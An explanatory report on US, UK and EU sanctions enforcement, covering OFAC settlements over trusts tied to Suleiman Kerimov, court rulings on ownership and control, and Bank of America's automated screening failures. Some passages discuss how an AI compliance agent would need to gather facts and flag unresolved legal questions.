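Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Action Shows Risk of Not Recognizing That Property Interests Include Any* (2025) treats GVA's knowledge as something that probably made its position worse. On that reading, GVA was liable because "property interest" is a broad term, and a firm that knew less could also have been liable.

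### IPI Partners

IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm that invests in data centres, knew less than GVA and took more precautions. OFAC (2025) describes the history in its December 2 settlement release. In 2017 a senior member of IPI's investment committee met first with a former banker who represented Kerimov and then with Gadzhiev. Definition committed $25 million to IPI's fund that September. In November the senior member spent an afternoon with Kerimov at his estate in Nice, and in March 2018, eight days before Kerimov was listed, Definition committed another $25 million.

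After the listing, IPI consulted outside lawyers who knew sanctions law. They read the trust documents, which showed that Kerimov was the original source of the money but gave him no role. The lawyers concluded that IPI did not have to block the account, because Kerimov did not formally own half of Definition. They also concluded that IPI did not need to ask more about where the money came from.

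IPI had not told the lawyers about the meetings. It also had not told them that someone had described the banker to the senior member as Kerimov's "gatekeeper", or that the senior member knew Gadzhiev spoke for Kerimov on investments.

IPI also screened the other names in the documents against the SDN List and found no matches. A Definition representative confirmed in writing that Kerimov was not affiliated with the company or its owners. Definition then attested that none of its money came from, or was invested for, anyone under OFAC sanctions. OFAC concluded that IPI had reason to know the attestation was inaccurate, since IPI understood that the money had come from Kerimov.

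IPI kept the investment for four years. OFAC counted 51 apparent violations: 18 requests to investors for capital, 20 distributions of profit and 13 management fees. It classed the case as not egregious, so the base penalty was the scheduled amount, $14,356,690. IPI settled for $11,485,352, which was 20 percent less. It might have paid less if it had cooperated from the start. IPI hired new lawyers and waived confidentiality so that OFAC could read its legal advice only after it received the Pre-Penalty Notice.

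### The trustee

A week later, on December 9, OFAC (2025) announced a $1,092,000 settlement with a lawyer and former US government official who had served as fiduciary of a Russian oligarch's family trust. OFAC names neither the oligarch nor the trust. It sanctioned the oligarch on the same day as Kerimov, but it also sanctioned other Russian businessmen that day. The law firm Davis Polk treats this case and the other two as concerning a single trust.

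The trustee had known the oligarch for years, professionally and to some extent socially. The oligarch had supplied almost all the trust's money. The grantor was a relative of his with no occupation and no income except what he provided. Another relative, whom OFAC calls "the Proxy", had no formal authority but often dealt with investors and fiduciaries on his behalf.

After the listing, the trustee consulted several law firms and hired outside lawyers with sanctions experience to investigate. The lawyers concluded that the trust did not appear to be blocked. OFAC believes they relied at least partly on the understanding that the Proxy had no real role in running the trust. But the Proxy stayed involved. OFAC found that the trustee should have recognised, from personal experience of the oligarch's circle, that this involvement meant the oligarch still controlled decisions, which indicated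 that he still had an interest in the property.

OFAC counted 122 apparent violations, including transfers between the trust's companies, payments to service providers and the opening and closing of accounts. The base penalty was $6,245,136, and the settlement was about 83 percent lower. OFAC credited the trustee's clean record and substantial cooperation. Under its Guidelines, those two factors normally reduce the penalty by at most 65 percent, and OFAC did not explain the rest of the reduction in its release.

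OFAC also held it against the trustee that a respectable lawyer's involvement had reassured others that they could keep serving the trust. Bloomberg's *Citi Oversaw $1 Billion for Trust US Tied to Sanctioned Oligarch* (2025) reports that Citigroup set up Heritage Trust and administered more than $1 billion of its transactions after Kerimov's listing. Citigroup had consulted the Treasury in 2018 and decided that it need not block the trust, according to Ukrainska Pravda's (2025) summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If that is accurate, one of the world's largest banks reached a conclusion that OFAC later rejected, even after consulting the regulator.

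### What the legal advice was worth

OFAC says in the IPI release that outside advice does not absolve a firm that violates sanctions. Liability is strict, and a lawyer's opinion does not change who has an interest in the property. But the advice probably did affect the penalties. IPI and the trustee relied on their lawyers' advice, and OFAC classed both cases as not egregious. GVA acted against part of the advice it received and paid the maximum penalty. The classification saved the trustee a great deal, because the base penalty for its 122 undisclosed violations would otherwise have been at least $46 million.

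The legal opinions failed in different ways. IPI's lawyers never heard the relevant facts. The trustee's lawyers investigated, but OFAC thinks they relied on an account of the Proxy's role, and that account was wrong. The law firm Paul Weiss advises clients to tell their lawyers everything material, including what they know informally through relationships. That advice would have helped IPI only if someone there had realised that an afternoon in Nice was relevant to share ownership.

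### The advisory of March 2026

On March 31, 2026, OFAC drew on these cases in an advisory, *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*. In one example of a transfer on paper only, an oligarch gave his private jet to a trust for his unsanctioned wife and kept flying in it. In another, the oligarch Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and stopped the foundations' money from passing through US banks before the government had listed the company or the foundations.

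The advisory lists seven red flags. Davis Polk objects that many of them can have innocent causes and gives examples for complex structures, family trusts and the timing of sales. Innocent explanations for the others are not hard to find.

| Red flag | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Terms that are not commercially reasonable | The owner needed to sell quickly |
| Transfer to a relative or close associate | Wealthy people often put assets in trust for their families |
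| No clear purpose, or a recipient without relevant experience | Inheritance planning |
| Needlessly complex structure in higher-risk jurisdictions | Commercial or legal reasons that outsiders can't see |
| The blocked person is still involved | A former owner is helping with the handover |
| Transfer close to the date of listing | Genuine sellers also want to get out at that point |
| Evasive answers about the blocked person | The respondent owes someone confidentiality |

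OFAC says that no factor, "alone or in combination with others", is determinative, and asks firms to weigh all the circumstances. An agent therefore can't just count red flags and block the property when the count reaches a set number. OFAC also says that a sale between unrelated parties, at fair market value and in a competitive market, would tend to show that the transfer was genuine. It recommends a review for red flags when a firm finds information that a blocked person used to have an interest in the property.

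### Has the threshold moved?

Davis Polk argues that the advisory erodes a line OFAC drew deliberately, when it gave up some reach over controlled companies in exchange for a test that firms could apply. FAQ 402 already warned about sham sales, but Davis Polk had understood that to mean sales in which the blocked person secretly kept an *ownership* interest. The 2026 advisory refers to interests of any kind. Davis Polk says that in the trust cases OFAC relied on the source of the money and on influence through intermediaries, without pointing to retained ownership. If that is enough, it is hard to see what would keep the exception from displacing the ownership test. Davis Polk also complains that OFAC gives no guidance on how to clear a red flag and proceed. That is slightly too strong, given what OFAC says about arm's-length sales, but evidence of such a sale can't help with a family trust,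 where there was no sale.

OFAC presents the advisory as a supplement to the 50 Percent Rule. It says the advisory is explanatory, has no force of law and changes no legal obligation, and that OFAC does not want to disrupt legitimate, good-faith dealings. Several law firms find this position coherent. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* calls the argument about the 50 Percent Rule "tempting" but points out that the regulations have always prohibited dealings in which a blocked person has any interest whatsoever. Whether the company itself is blocked is only the first question. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the rule as a minimum for a firm's checks. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* suggests that OFAC could reconcile the advisory with the rule by saying that a property interest can exist without shares, and adds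 that the advisory may help OFAC show fair notice in later cases.

GVA's case requires little new doctrine. Even Davis Polk accepts that a deal with an unblocked company is unlawful if the company acts as a go-between for a blocked person. GVA sent sale terms to a man it knew spoke for Kerimov, after its own lawyers had warned against doing so. At least the attempted sales in 2019 and 2020 look unlawful on either reading.

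The other two cases support Davis Polk more. OFAC counted all 51 of IPI's payments, including routine fees, and the trustee's payments to ordinary service providers. That makes sense only if the assets themselves were blocked. In the trustee's case, OFAC inferred the property interest from control exercised through a relative. FAQ 398 still formally holds, because control is evidence of an interest here and does not block a company by itself. But that distinction may not be much help to a compliance officer deciding whether to freeze an account.

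Liability below the ownership threshold does have some limit. In all three cases the blocked person had supplied the money, and Paul Weiss stresses that OFAC's red flags apply where information suggests a "prior, documented interest". None of the cases concerns a company whose listed chairman had never funded it or owned most of it. OFAC also says in the IPI release that analyzing share ownership may be enough in some cases. So the threshold still settles many ordinary questions, but it is no longer safe to rely on once a blocked person's money appears in the property's history.

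All three parties also had personal knowledge, so the cases don't show how OFAC would treat a firm that held the same documents but had never met anyone involved. OFAC limits its promise about good faith to property "in which no blocked interest exists", so a firm that checks honestly but wrongly concludes that there is no such interest is still strictly liable.

### What an agent would have needed

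Suppose IPI had given an AI agent the ownership records for Definition in May 2018 and asked only whether blocked persons owned at least half of it. The agent would have found no shareholder on the sanctions list and, at the top of the ownership chain, a trust with no shares. If it recorded the missing percentage as zero, it would have concluded, as IPI's lawyers did, that Definition was not blocked.

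Running the calculation twice, as for any unknown holder, would have given a better answer: undecided, depending on Heritage Trust. An agent that also read the trust documents would have seen that Kerimov supplied the money, which under the 2026 advisory is a reason to look for red flags. It still would not have known who made the decisions. Those facts were elsewhere:

| Fact | Where a record might exist | Case |
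|---|---|---|
| Kerimov discussed investments in person | Travel bookings, calendars, meeting notes | GVA, IPI |
| "The Investor" meant Kerimov | Messages from Gadzhiev, read together with the 2016 visits | GVA |
| Gadzhiev saw the sale terms before the fiduciary did | Dates and recipients of emails | GVA |
| The banker was Kerimov's "gatekeeper" | Notes of the introduction, or only one person's memory | IPI |
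| A relative with no formal role stayed involved | Correspondence after the listing | Trustee |

Some of this evidence is easy to interpret once someone looks. Bloomberg's *Sanctioned ‘Russian Gatsby’ Trust Aided by Wall Street Firms* (2026) describes how the head of the New York hedge fund Mantle Ridge flew to Moscow to pitch an investment to Kerimov, then wrote to Kerimov's nephew that he had been "impressed" with his uncle. The pitch was lawful, since it came about six months after the fund's founding in 2016, well before Kerimov was sanctioned in April 2018. After that date, an agent could learn from such an email in a firm's archive that the nephew was a channel to a blocked person, which no shareholder register would show.

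An agent with access to the archive would also have to weigh documents against each other. IPI's file contained a clean screening result, a lawyer's conclusion and two written assurances, and a model that counted reassuring documents would have cleared the account. But both assurances came from Definition's side, the lawyers had worked from incomplete facts, and the screening could find only names already on the list. One calendar entry for the meeting in Nice should have outweighed all of them, at least enough to send the question back to the lawyers with the missing facts.

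Some of the facts may never have been written down, so the agent would have to ask people. It could ask who first introduced the investor, whether anyone at the firm has met the person behind the money, and whose approval the investor's representative waits for. At IPI, the senior member who could have answered these questions had also brought in the $50 million, so the agent should ask others too and compare the answers with the firm's travel and email records. At a firm that had never met Kerimov or his relatives, these searches would have found nothing, and the agent could only have reported that the trust's status was unresolved.

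## Court rulings on unclear ownership and control rules

IPI and the trustee both settled, so no judge ruled on OFAC's view of what the law required of them. Firms seldom sue OFAC, but an oil company and a car stereo seller did, and their cases show that judges treat doubt about the law differently from doubt about the facts. In Britain, the same questions often arise between private parties, when one owes the other money and argues that sanctions forbid it to pay.

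### Exxon's contracts with Rosneft

On April 28, 2014, the US Treasury put Igor Sechin on the SDN List. Sechin ran Rosneft, a Russian state-owned oil company that the Treasury had not sanctioned. On May 23 he signed eight contracts with ExxonMobil for Rosneft, all completing or extending deals from 2013. Exxon did not ask OFAC beforehand whether it could accept his signature. OFAC later imposed a $2 million penalty on Exxon. The sanctions barred Americans from receiving services from a blocked person, and OFAC reasoned that Sechin had performed a service for Exxon by signing.

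In *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Mnuchin* (2019), Judge Jane Boyle of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas cancelled OFAC's penalty against Exxon because the agency had not given the company fair notice. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process bars an agency from punishing a firm for breaking a rule whose meaning the firm had no fair chance to learn. Notice is fair if a firm acting in good faith could read the regulations and the agency's public statements and identify with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expected.

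The regulations failed that test because they did not explain what counts as "receipt" of a service. Boyle accepted that signing a contract could be a service. Exxon received that service from Sechin if any resulting benefit counts, because his signature bound Rosneft to perform. But if the blocked person has to be working for the American party's benefit, Exxon did not receive it, because Sechin was serving only Rosneft.

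Official statements conflicted. The White House had said that it was targeting the personal assets of men like Sechin and not the companies they managed. The Treasury had said that transactions "involving" these men were generally prohibited. OFAC also relied on a 2013 FAQ in which it had warned firms not to sign contracts with a blocked Burmese minister, even if his ministry was not blocked. But in its regulations for both Burma and Ukraine, OFAC had warned that it might interpret similar wording differently in different programmes. Boyle held that OFAC could not keep that freedom and also expect Exxon to assume that it would interpret the two programmes the same way.

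Boyle disregarded newspaper reports that dealings with Rosneft were still allowed, because a firm could not in good faith treat the press as regulatory guidance. She also disregarded an internal email in which a senior OFAC official acknowledged "confusion" about new contracts with a listed person, since firms cannot see such emails. She counted Exxon's failure to ask OFAC against it and called its decision to go ahead "risky—and perhaps imprudent". She thought the public record would probably have made a good-faith company hesitate, but that was not enough for a penalty. An AI agent that stops whenever a careful reader would hesitate will therefore sometimes stop deals that OFAC could not lawfully punish.

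### Why fair notice is a narrow defence

Exxon knew who Sechin was and what he was signing, and its defence concerned only the meaning of the rule. Boyle said that the 50 Percent Rule would clearly have prohibited the contracts if Sechin had owned half of Rosneft. A company that failed to discover such a stake could not have used Exxon's defence, because it would have had fair notice of the rule, and it could still have been strictly liable.

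The defence also disappears once the agency clears up the ambiguity. On August 13, 2014, less than twelve weeks after Sechin signed, OFAC published its FAQ on contracts signed by blocked people. Boyle treated the FAQ as some support for Exxon's claim that the rule had been unclear in May. A company that signed the same papers that September could hardly have made the same claim.

Agencies don't have to anticipate every case. Boyle quoted an earlier ruling that requiring explicit notice of every conceivable violation would leave "large loopholes". JD Supra's *Court vacates $2 million OFAC penalty* adds that her decision rests on unusual facts and does not bind courts outside her district. She also never decided whether the regulations prohibited the contracts. Exxon got the ruling more than five years after signing them, and a bank that must decide on a payment the same day can't wait for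 a court.

IPI might have argued that it lacked fair notice because OFAC had not told private equity firms in any publication by 2018 that the source of a trust's money could matter more than who owned the shares. OFAC would presumably have answered that its regulations had always covered any interest in property. The fair-notice argument is weaker for payments made after the March 2026 advisory.

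### What a seller had reason to know

Epsilon Electronics, a California car audio wholesaler, lost most of its case because of facts it could have found online. Between 2008 and 2012 it sent 39 shipments, worth about $3.4 million, to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai. The Iran regulations forbid exports to a third country if the seller knows, or has "reason to know", that the buyer specifically intends to send the goods on to Iran. OFAC imposed a penalty of $4,073,000.

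In *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. TREA, et al* (2017), the D.C. Circuit upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments. On its public, English-language website, Asra boasted of its sales network in Iran and listed dealers only in Iran. The court held that Epsilon had reason to know what was on the site. There was also evidence of actual knowledge, because Epsilon had copied photographs from the site into a gallery labelled "Iran" on its own website. OFAC did not have to prove that any of the goods reached Iran. The judges compared an export to a birthday card that someone has posted to their brother, which has been sent even if it is still on the way.

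The evidence for the last five shipments, all in 2012, was different. A manager at Asra had been emailing Epsilon about a shop he planned to open in Dubai, and an Epsilon co-owner had promised him the local market. Epsilon might well have believed that these goods were for the shop. OFAC suspected otherwise, but in its penalty notice it treated all 39 shipments as a unit and never mentioned the emails. The court sent the findings on these five shipments back to OFAC for a better explanation, along with the whole penalty calculation. An AI agent could make the same mistake by judging a customer once and copying the conclusion into every later file.

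Both companies won something, but Epsilon had a much harder standard to meet. The D.C. Circuit upholds OFAC's factual findings if "more than a scintilla" of evidence supports them, which can be less than the balance of probabilities. Boyle owed OFAC no deference on the constitutional question in Exxon's case. Epsilon might have done better with Exxon's argument. One of the three judges, Laurence Silberman, thought the regulation was ambiguous about whether the goods had to reach Iran. Epsilon had not objected to OFAC interpreting an ambiguous rule for the first time in a penalty case, and Silberman wrote in a footnote that he would have been inclined to reject liability entirely if it had.

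The "reason to know" requirement is part of the rule on exports through third countries. The court said nobody considered that a strict-liability rule. A bank that pays a blocked company has no equivalent defence.

### Ownership or control in Britain

British sanctions cover companies that a listed person owns or controls. Under regulation 7 of the Russia regulations, a company is covered if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the listed person (P) holds more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, or has the right to appoint or remove most of its board. The second is that it is reasonable to expect that P "would (if P chose to) be able" to have the company's affairs run as P wishes, in most cases or in significant respects, by whatever means.

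A former owner with no shares might meet the second condition if the directors still did as he told them, so a firm can't test for it just by adding up percentages. The words "if P chose to" also mean that a firm may have to consider power that nobody has used, which British officials call hypothetical control.

Paying such a company is a crime only if the payer knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, that they are doing so. Since 2022, however, the Treasury has been able to impose a civil penalty without proving knowledge or suspicion. British firms therefore face strict civil liability, as American firms do, but they also have to judge who could influence a company.

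### How far a president's control reaches

Vladimir Putin is on the British sanctions list. If control includes political power, he might control every company in Russia, and a British firm would need a licence to pay any of them. The Court of Appeal came close to that conclusion in October 2023.

National Bank Trust, a Russian bank 99 percent owned by Russia's central bank, and another bank sued Boris Mints and his sons in London for about $850 million. The banks alleged a conspiracy to replace good loans with nearly worthless bonds. The Mints family argued that the English courts could not give judgment for National Bank Trust because Putin and the central bank's governor, both under sanctions, controlled it.

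The Mints family lost in the Court of Appeal in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023). The judges held that a court may enter judgment even for a sanctioned party, so they did not need to decide who controlled National Bank Trust. They nevertheless said that Putin, the governor of Russia's central bank or both controlled it, and that Regulation 7 contains no exception for power that comes with political office. The trial judge had read in such an exception, partly to avoid concluding that Putin controlled everything in Russia. The Court of Appeal replied that this conclusion might well be correct, and that if the government disliked it, ministers and Parliament should change the wording.

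Because these remarks were not needed to decide the appeal, they did not bind lower courts. The High Court took a different view less than six weeks later. Litasco, a Swiss oil trader owned by the Russian company Lukoil, had sold a cargo of Nigerian crude to Der Mond, a Senegalese company. Der Mond still owed more than €44 million when Litasco called in the debt, and argued that sanctions prevented it from paying.

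In the High Court case *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA & Anor* (2023), Mr Justice Foxton held that Regulation 7 concerns influence that already exists, not influence that someone could acquire. Der Mond first suggested that Lukoil's listed founder, Vagit Alekperov, controlled Litasco. But Alekperov had resigned after his listing and appeared to hold only 8.5 percent of Lukoil, and there was no evidence that he still directed it. Der Mond also suggested that Putin controlled Litasco. Foxton was willing to assume that Putin could take over the company if he decided to, but treating that as control would arguably mean that Putin also controlled companies he had never heard of.

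Foxton distinguished the earlier case on its facts. National Bank Trust belonged to a central bank that, on the evidence in that case, worked as an arm of the Russian state, whereas Lukoil was not state-owned. He also reasoned that Der Mond would be paying Putin indirectly only if Putin could decide how Litasco used the funds, which he thought wholly improbable. Der Mond's contractual sanctions defence also failed for reasons unrelated to control.

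His reading is sensible, though the words "if P chose to" make it less obvious than he suggests. The best way to fit it to the text is probably to distinguish influence a person already has from power he would still have to acquire. A founder on the sanctions list whose old deputies would obey a telephone call has influence now, even if he never calls, but a president who would first have to seize the company does not. Many real cases fall between the two, such as a private company whose directors would probably do whatever the Kremlin asked.

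### Guidance and rulings since Litasco

The British government responded with new guidance on November 17, 2023, two days after the Litasco judgment (Ruck, Naylor and Skilton, 2023, *Cos. Must Monitor Sanctions Regime As Law Remains Unclear*). In the guidance, quoted in Comsure's *Sanctions Mints 2 Russian banks Mr Putin and the question of control*, the government says it does not consider that Putin controls every entity in the Russian economy "merely by virtue of his occupation of the Russian Presidency". Under the guidance, a firm should conclude that somebody controls a private company only when there is enough evidence in the particular case. The guidance shows firms how officials interpret the law, but it can't overrule a court, and the government did not change the wording of Regulation 7.

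Later rulings have also depended on evidence. In 2024, trustees handling a bankruptcy asked the High Court whether they had to treat several Russian creditor banks as sanctioned. The court told them to treat the banks as not sanctioned unless new evidence suggested otherwise, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *High Court highlights four distinct categories of control* (2024). In 2025, the court considered a contract clause that one party had invoked because of sanctions concerns. Reed Smith's *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v. 2Rivers Pte Ltd (formerly Coral Energy Pte Ltd)* interprets that judgment to mean that a party must establish control on the facts, and that an opaque ownership structure is not enough by itself.

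Under section 44 of Britain's main sanctions statute, a firm that wrongly refuses to pay is not liable to the other party if it reasonably believed that sanctions required the refusal. Steinmetz (2026), in *Applying UK Sanctions to group structures*, explains that the firm must actually hold the belief and that the belief must be objectively reasonable. An agent's log could help prove that the belief was reasonable, but proving that the firm held it is difficult if no person there ever considered the case.

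Firms still find the test hard to apply. In February 2026 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces financial sanctions for the British Treasury, asked them about hypothetical control. Crowell & Moring's *UK Government Seeks Evidence on Ownership and Control in Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) describes this as fact-finding, not a proposal for imminent reform. OFSI received 42 responses. O'Kane's *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (2026) reports that the problem comes up most often under the Russia sanctions, in cases involving state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Respondents also complained about the cost of making these assessments on limited information. OFSI said it would keep reviewing the responses and told firms to continue using the existing guidance in the meantime.

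### The EU test

The EU's main Russia regulation freezes everything "belonging to, owned, held or controlled by" a listed person. It also forbids anyone to make funds available to that person, directly or indirectly. England's High Court had to apply these provisions in *LLC Eurochem North-West-2 & Anor v Societe Generale SA & Ors* (2025). EuroChem, a group linked to the Russian billionaire Andrey Melnichenko, had demanded payment under bonds issued by two banks. The banks refused because Melnichenko was on the EU list.

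A trust in Bermuda held the EuroChem group, and Melnichenko had purportedly resigned as one of its beneficiaries, according to McDermott (2025), the law firm that acted for another party to the case. The court still found that he owned the company. Fountain Court's *Commercial Court dismisses c. €212 million claim in a significant judgment* (2025) reports two reasons. Under the EU regulation, the beneficiary of a discretionary trust, in which the trustee decides who gets what, counts as the owner of its assets. Melnichenko had also kept so much control that this was not a true discretionary trust. The first reason meant that the court did not need to work out what fraction of the trust belonged to him, a problem that the American percentage rules leave open.

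EU law is more flexible about the consequences of ownership or control. On the court's reading, a listed person's control of a company is presumed to extend to all of its assets, including those of its subsidiaries. A party can rebut this presumption by proving that the listed person will not use or benefit from the funds. Steinmetz gives the example of an effective firewall, which removes the listed person from daily operations and prevents them from accessing the money.

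British courts have not yet adopted the same presumption, but they may, since the Court of Appeal has said that Parliament meant to continue the EU system without substantive change. Steinmetz points out that the presumption is hard to reconcile with Regulation 7, whose phrase "owned or controlled" suggests that ownership is enough without control.

### One company under three tests

Suppose X is on the American, British and EU sanctions lists and owns 45 percent of Harbour Light Trading. No other listed person has a stake. The company's constitution lets X appoint three of its five directors. After his listing, Harbour Light set up a firewall under which X takes no part in the business, an outside accountant checks every payment, and X's dividends go into a frozen account. He keeps the right to appoint directors. Banks in Ohio, London and Frankfurt each receive an instruction to pay Harbour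 Light $5,000, and each applies only its own law.

| | Ohio | London | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X's 45 percent stake** | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Not decisive if X has control |
| **X's right to choose most of the board** | Does not block the company | Meets the first condition | Very probably control |
| **The firewall** | Not needed for this result | Perhaps irrelevant | May rebut the presumption |
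| **Can the bank pay?** | Yes, with caution, if X is not involved | Not without a licence, on the plain wording | Yes, if the evidence shows that X cannot benefit |

Small changes to the facts can reverse the American and British answers. If X had exactly 50 percent and no special rights over the board, the company would be blocked in the United States, but his shares alone would not meet the British test, which requires more than half. If X and an unrelated listed person each held 30 percent, OFAC would add the stakes together and treat the company as blocked because the total is 60 percent. Regulation 7 refers to what one person holds, so the British rule would probably not cover the company unless the owners acted together or one of them controlled it. An agent that applied the British rule everywhere because it seemed stricter would therefore miss some companies that are blocked in the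 United States.

### Questions that more searching cannot answer

The three banks agree on every fact about Harbour Light. An agent could order the company's constitution again or read another year of the accountant's reports, and the London bank would still not know whether a firewall matters under British law. If two competent lawyers with the same complete file would still disagree, the agent should stop searching and report that the remaining question is about law. It should give each competing reading, its source, and whether the bank could pay under it.

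The facts an agent should look for also depend on which reading of control it applies. On Foxton's view, an agent checking a private Russian company should look for signs that a listed person already influences it, such as directors who take his instructions. If the power to seize a company were enough for control, that evidence would not matter, because Putin could presumably seize any private Russian company. A lawyer should decide which reading applies before the agent spends hours searching, and the agent should record that decision so that the bank can reopen the affected cases if a higher court disagrees.

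An AI agent also has to track how much authority each text carries. If it retrieved only the Court of Appeal's remarks, it might freeze the money of every Russian company. Those remarks did not bind Foxton, his ruling does not bind the Court of Appeal, and the November 2023 guidance binds neither. A summary that presented all three as "the law on control" would hide the disagreement from the person who has to resolve it.

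That person can sometimes get an answer from outside the firm. The bankruptcy trustees asked a judge before treating anyone as sanctioned or unsanctioned. A bank can apply for a licence, though Steinmetz warns that this can take a long time and that the bank must not pay in the meantime. It can also ask the regulator what a rule means. Exxon could have asked OFAC before Sechin signed, though the internal email about "confusion" suggests OFAC might not have had an answer ready.

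## Bank of America and other failures of automated screening

Bank of America had a simpler problem than the London bank in the Harbour Light example, which could not tell what the law required. OFAC had already blocked the parties and Bank of America's software was checking for them, but many payments went through anyway. On October 13, 2026, the bank agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 to settle 475 apparent violations. Between September 2021 and April 2025, it had handled about $14.8 million that it should have stopped under sanctions programmes covering Russia, Belarus, Iran, Burma, Somalia, drug trafficking and terrorism. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) summarises OFAC's release, which traces the violations to four causes.

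| Cause | Apparent violations | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Payments routed through blocked banks | 403 | $14,340,100 |
| Exact matches ranked too low | 31 | $56,258 |
| Outdated copies of the SDN List | 32 | $247,371 |
| Mishandled business accounts | 9 | About $190,000 |

The Treasury announced far larger money-laundering penalties against the bank on the same day. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion, which includes a credit for $750 million the bank owed its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), as TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration's Anti-Corruption Priorities* explains. Those penalties were imposed under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to run anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious transactions. The bank admits the violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), whereas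 its settlement with OFAC covers only apparent violations. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* separates the amounts in its text, but an agent that took the sanctions penalty from the headline would overstate it about a hundredfold.

### Payments through blocked banks

If the importer's bank in Ohio has no account with the payee's bank in Dubai, it sends the $5,000 through one or more intermediary banks. In May 2021 Bank of America automated the choice of intermediaries. Its software picked them from an outside vendor's "routing directory", although employees sometimes entered a route by hand and customers could name banks. The bank screened each payment once the details were complete.

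In March 2022, after the first sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the bank learned that the directory included blocked banks. Screening should still have stopped the payments. Some went out shortly after OFAC blocked a bank, before Bank of America had updated its filter. In other cases the software raised an alert, but an analyst mistook it for a false match and approved the payment. Others went out without review because of an "alert suppression rule", which hides a new alert if it meets exactly the same criteria as one an analyst has already cleared.

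Such a rule saves analysts from checking the same innocent namesake's date of birth every month when a customer makes a regular payment to him. But it also repeats mistakes. If an analyst wrongly clears an alert on a blocked bank, the software releases the same payment every time it recurs. A correct clearance can also go out of date if OFAC later blocks the cleared party.

An AI agent that looks up how the firm decided similar alerts could repeat the firm's past errors. The firm should store each clearance with the sanctions list entry and customer details it was based on, and cancel the clearance when either changes. That would not catch a clearance that was wrong from the start, so someone also has to recheck a sample of old decisions.

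Bank of America tried several fixes, and in January 2023 it began removing blocked banks from the directory automatically. In all, 403 payments went through 35 blocked banks, 32 of which were blocked under the Russia programme. The last payment went through in March 2025, more than two years after the automatic removals began, perhaps because employees and customers could still choose intermediaries themselves.

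The bank had known since March 2022 that it had processed payments involving blocked banks, and it told OFAC more than once that it was investigating. But it ran only one narrow lookback (a search of past transactions for violations). In December 2024 the OCC (2024) issued an order against the bank for deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering and sanctions programmes. A month later OFAC subpoenaed the bank about recent lookbacks, and the bank found the full extent of the problem only after that.

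OFAC nevertheless classed the case as not egregious. It had been harsher in 2014, when the same bank paid $16,562,700 over transactions worth about $91,000 in total. OFAC found 79 of those transactions egregious because the bank had left a known flaw in its screening tool for more than two years, which kept the tool from identifying possible matches to listed people with multi-part last names. The bank acted faster on the routing directory, which may explain the milder classification, but leaving the lookback unfinished for almost three years seems about as careless.

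### Smaller failures in the same settlement

The bank's customer screening system ranked alerts by urgency. Because of a design flaw, it gave some alerts low or medium priority even when a customer's name and date of birth both matched a listed person exactly. Reviewers were slow to reach those alerts, and three listed people went on using their bank accounts and credit cards. The bank fixed the ranking in February 2024, six months after identifying the problem. A bank could check for this flaw by entering everyone on the SDN List as a new customer in a test copy of its system and confirming that each resulting alert gets top priority.

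The bank also screened against outdated lists. For five weeks in May and June 2023, a vendor's error kept OFAC's changes out of its screening list, and the bank processed six payments for listed entities. Another US bank caught one of them, so Bank of America would get no self-disclosure credit for that payment. It took about another month to find the vendor's error. On February 7, 2025, the bank's own systems failed to load the previous day's additions, and it processed 26 payments for a ship management company listed under the terrorism programme. This time the bank ran a lookback and reported the payments itself.

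An AI agent that reviews alerts could not have prevented either of these list failures, because a name missing from the file produces no alert. It might have helped with a business account in the same settlement. In May 2023 an analyst wrongly dismissed an alert on a newly listed person. The alert showed that this person owned a business, which was therefore blocked too. The bank rescreened all its customers that September while changing software and got more alerts than it could handle. It did not recognise that the business was blocked until about July 2024, after six transactions worth $340 in total. An agent could have read the whole backlog within days, but it would also have had to recognise that the person's ownership meant the business was blocked.

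In the last failure, the bank correctly restricted two business accounts in April 2025 because OFAC had listed someone with authority to sign for them. About a week later the owner, the listed person's adult child, asked the bank to close the accounts and move the money to an unrestricted one. Staff in the anti-money-laundering department misunderstood the restriction and agreed, and the branch moved $189,869. Sanctions staff froze the money before the owner could use it, but the transfer was still an apparent violation. An agent that handles account closures could make the same mistake if it could see that an account was restricted but not why.

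### Reconstructing the penalty

OFAC found that the bank had voluntarily disclosed 62 of the violations and had not disclosed the other 413. Under the penalty table, the base penalty in a case that is not egregious is then:

Base penalty = scheduled amounts for the 413 undisclosed violations + half the value of the 62 disclosed ones = $11,662,930

OFAC did not publish the size of every payment, so outsiders can't calculate the two parts separately. For an undisclosed payment of up to $377,700, the scheduled amount is at least as large as the payment. If the bank had disclosed nothing and every payment had been below that size, the base penalty would have been at least $14.8 million. The actual base penalty was about $3.2 million lower, so either some undisclosed payments exceeded $377,700, or the 62 disclosed transactions came to more than $6.3 million, an average of over $100,000 each. In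 both cases, a fairly small number of large payments made up much of the total, although the average payment through a blocked bank was about $35,600.

If the bank had disclosed everything in time, its base penalty would have been at most $7.4 million, half the total value. If OFAC had classified the whole case as egregious, the base penalty would have been at least $168 million. The classification therefore mattered far more than the disclosure, and it depends more on OFAC's judgment than any other part of the calculation.

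The bank paid the full base penalty. Mr. Sanctions concludes that it got no credit for cooperating or fixing its systems. That is plausible, since OFAC complained of piecemeal disclosures and slow answers, but the amount alone doesn't prove it. IMG Academy, the Florida boarding school, also paid its full base penalty, even though OFAC listed its cooperation and prompt fixes as mitigating factors. The aggravating factors presumably offset them.

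### Apple and the missing full stops

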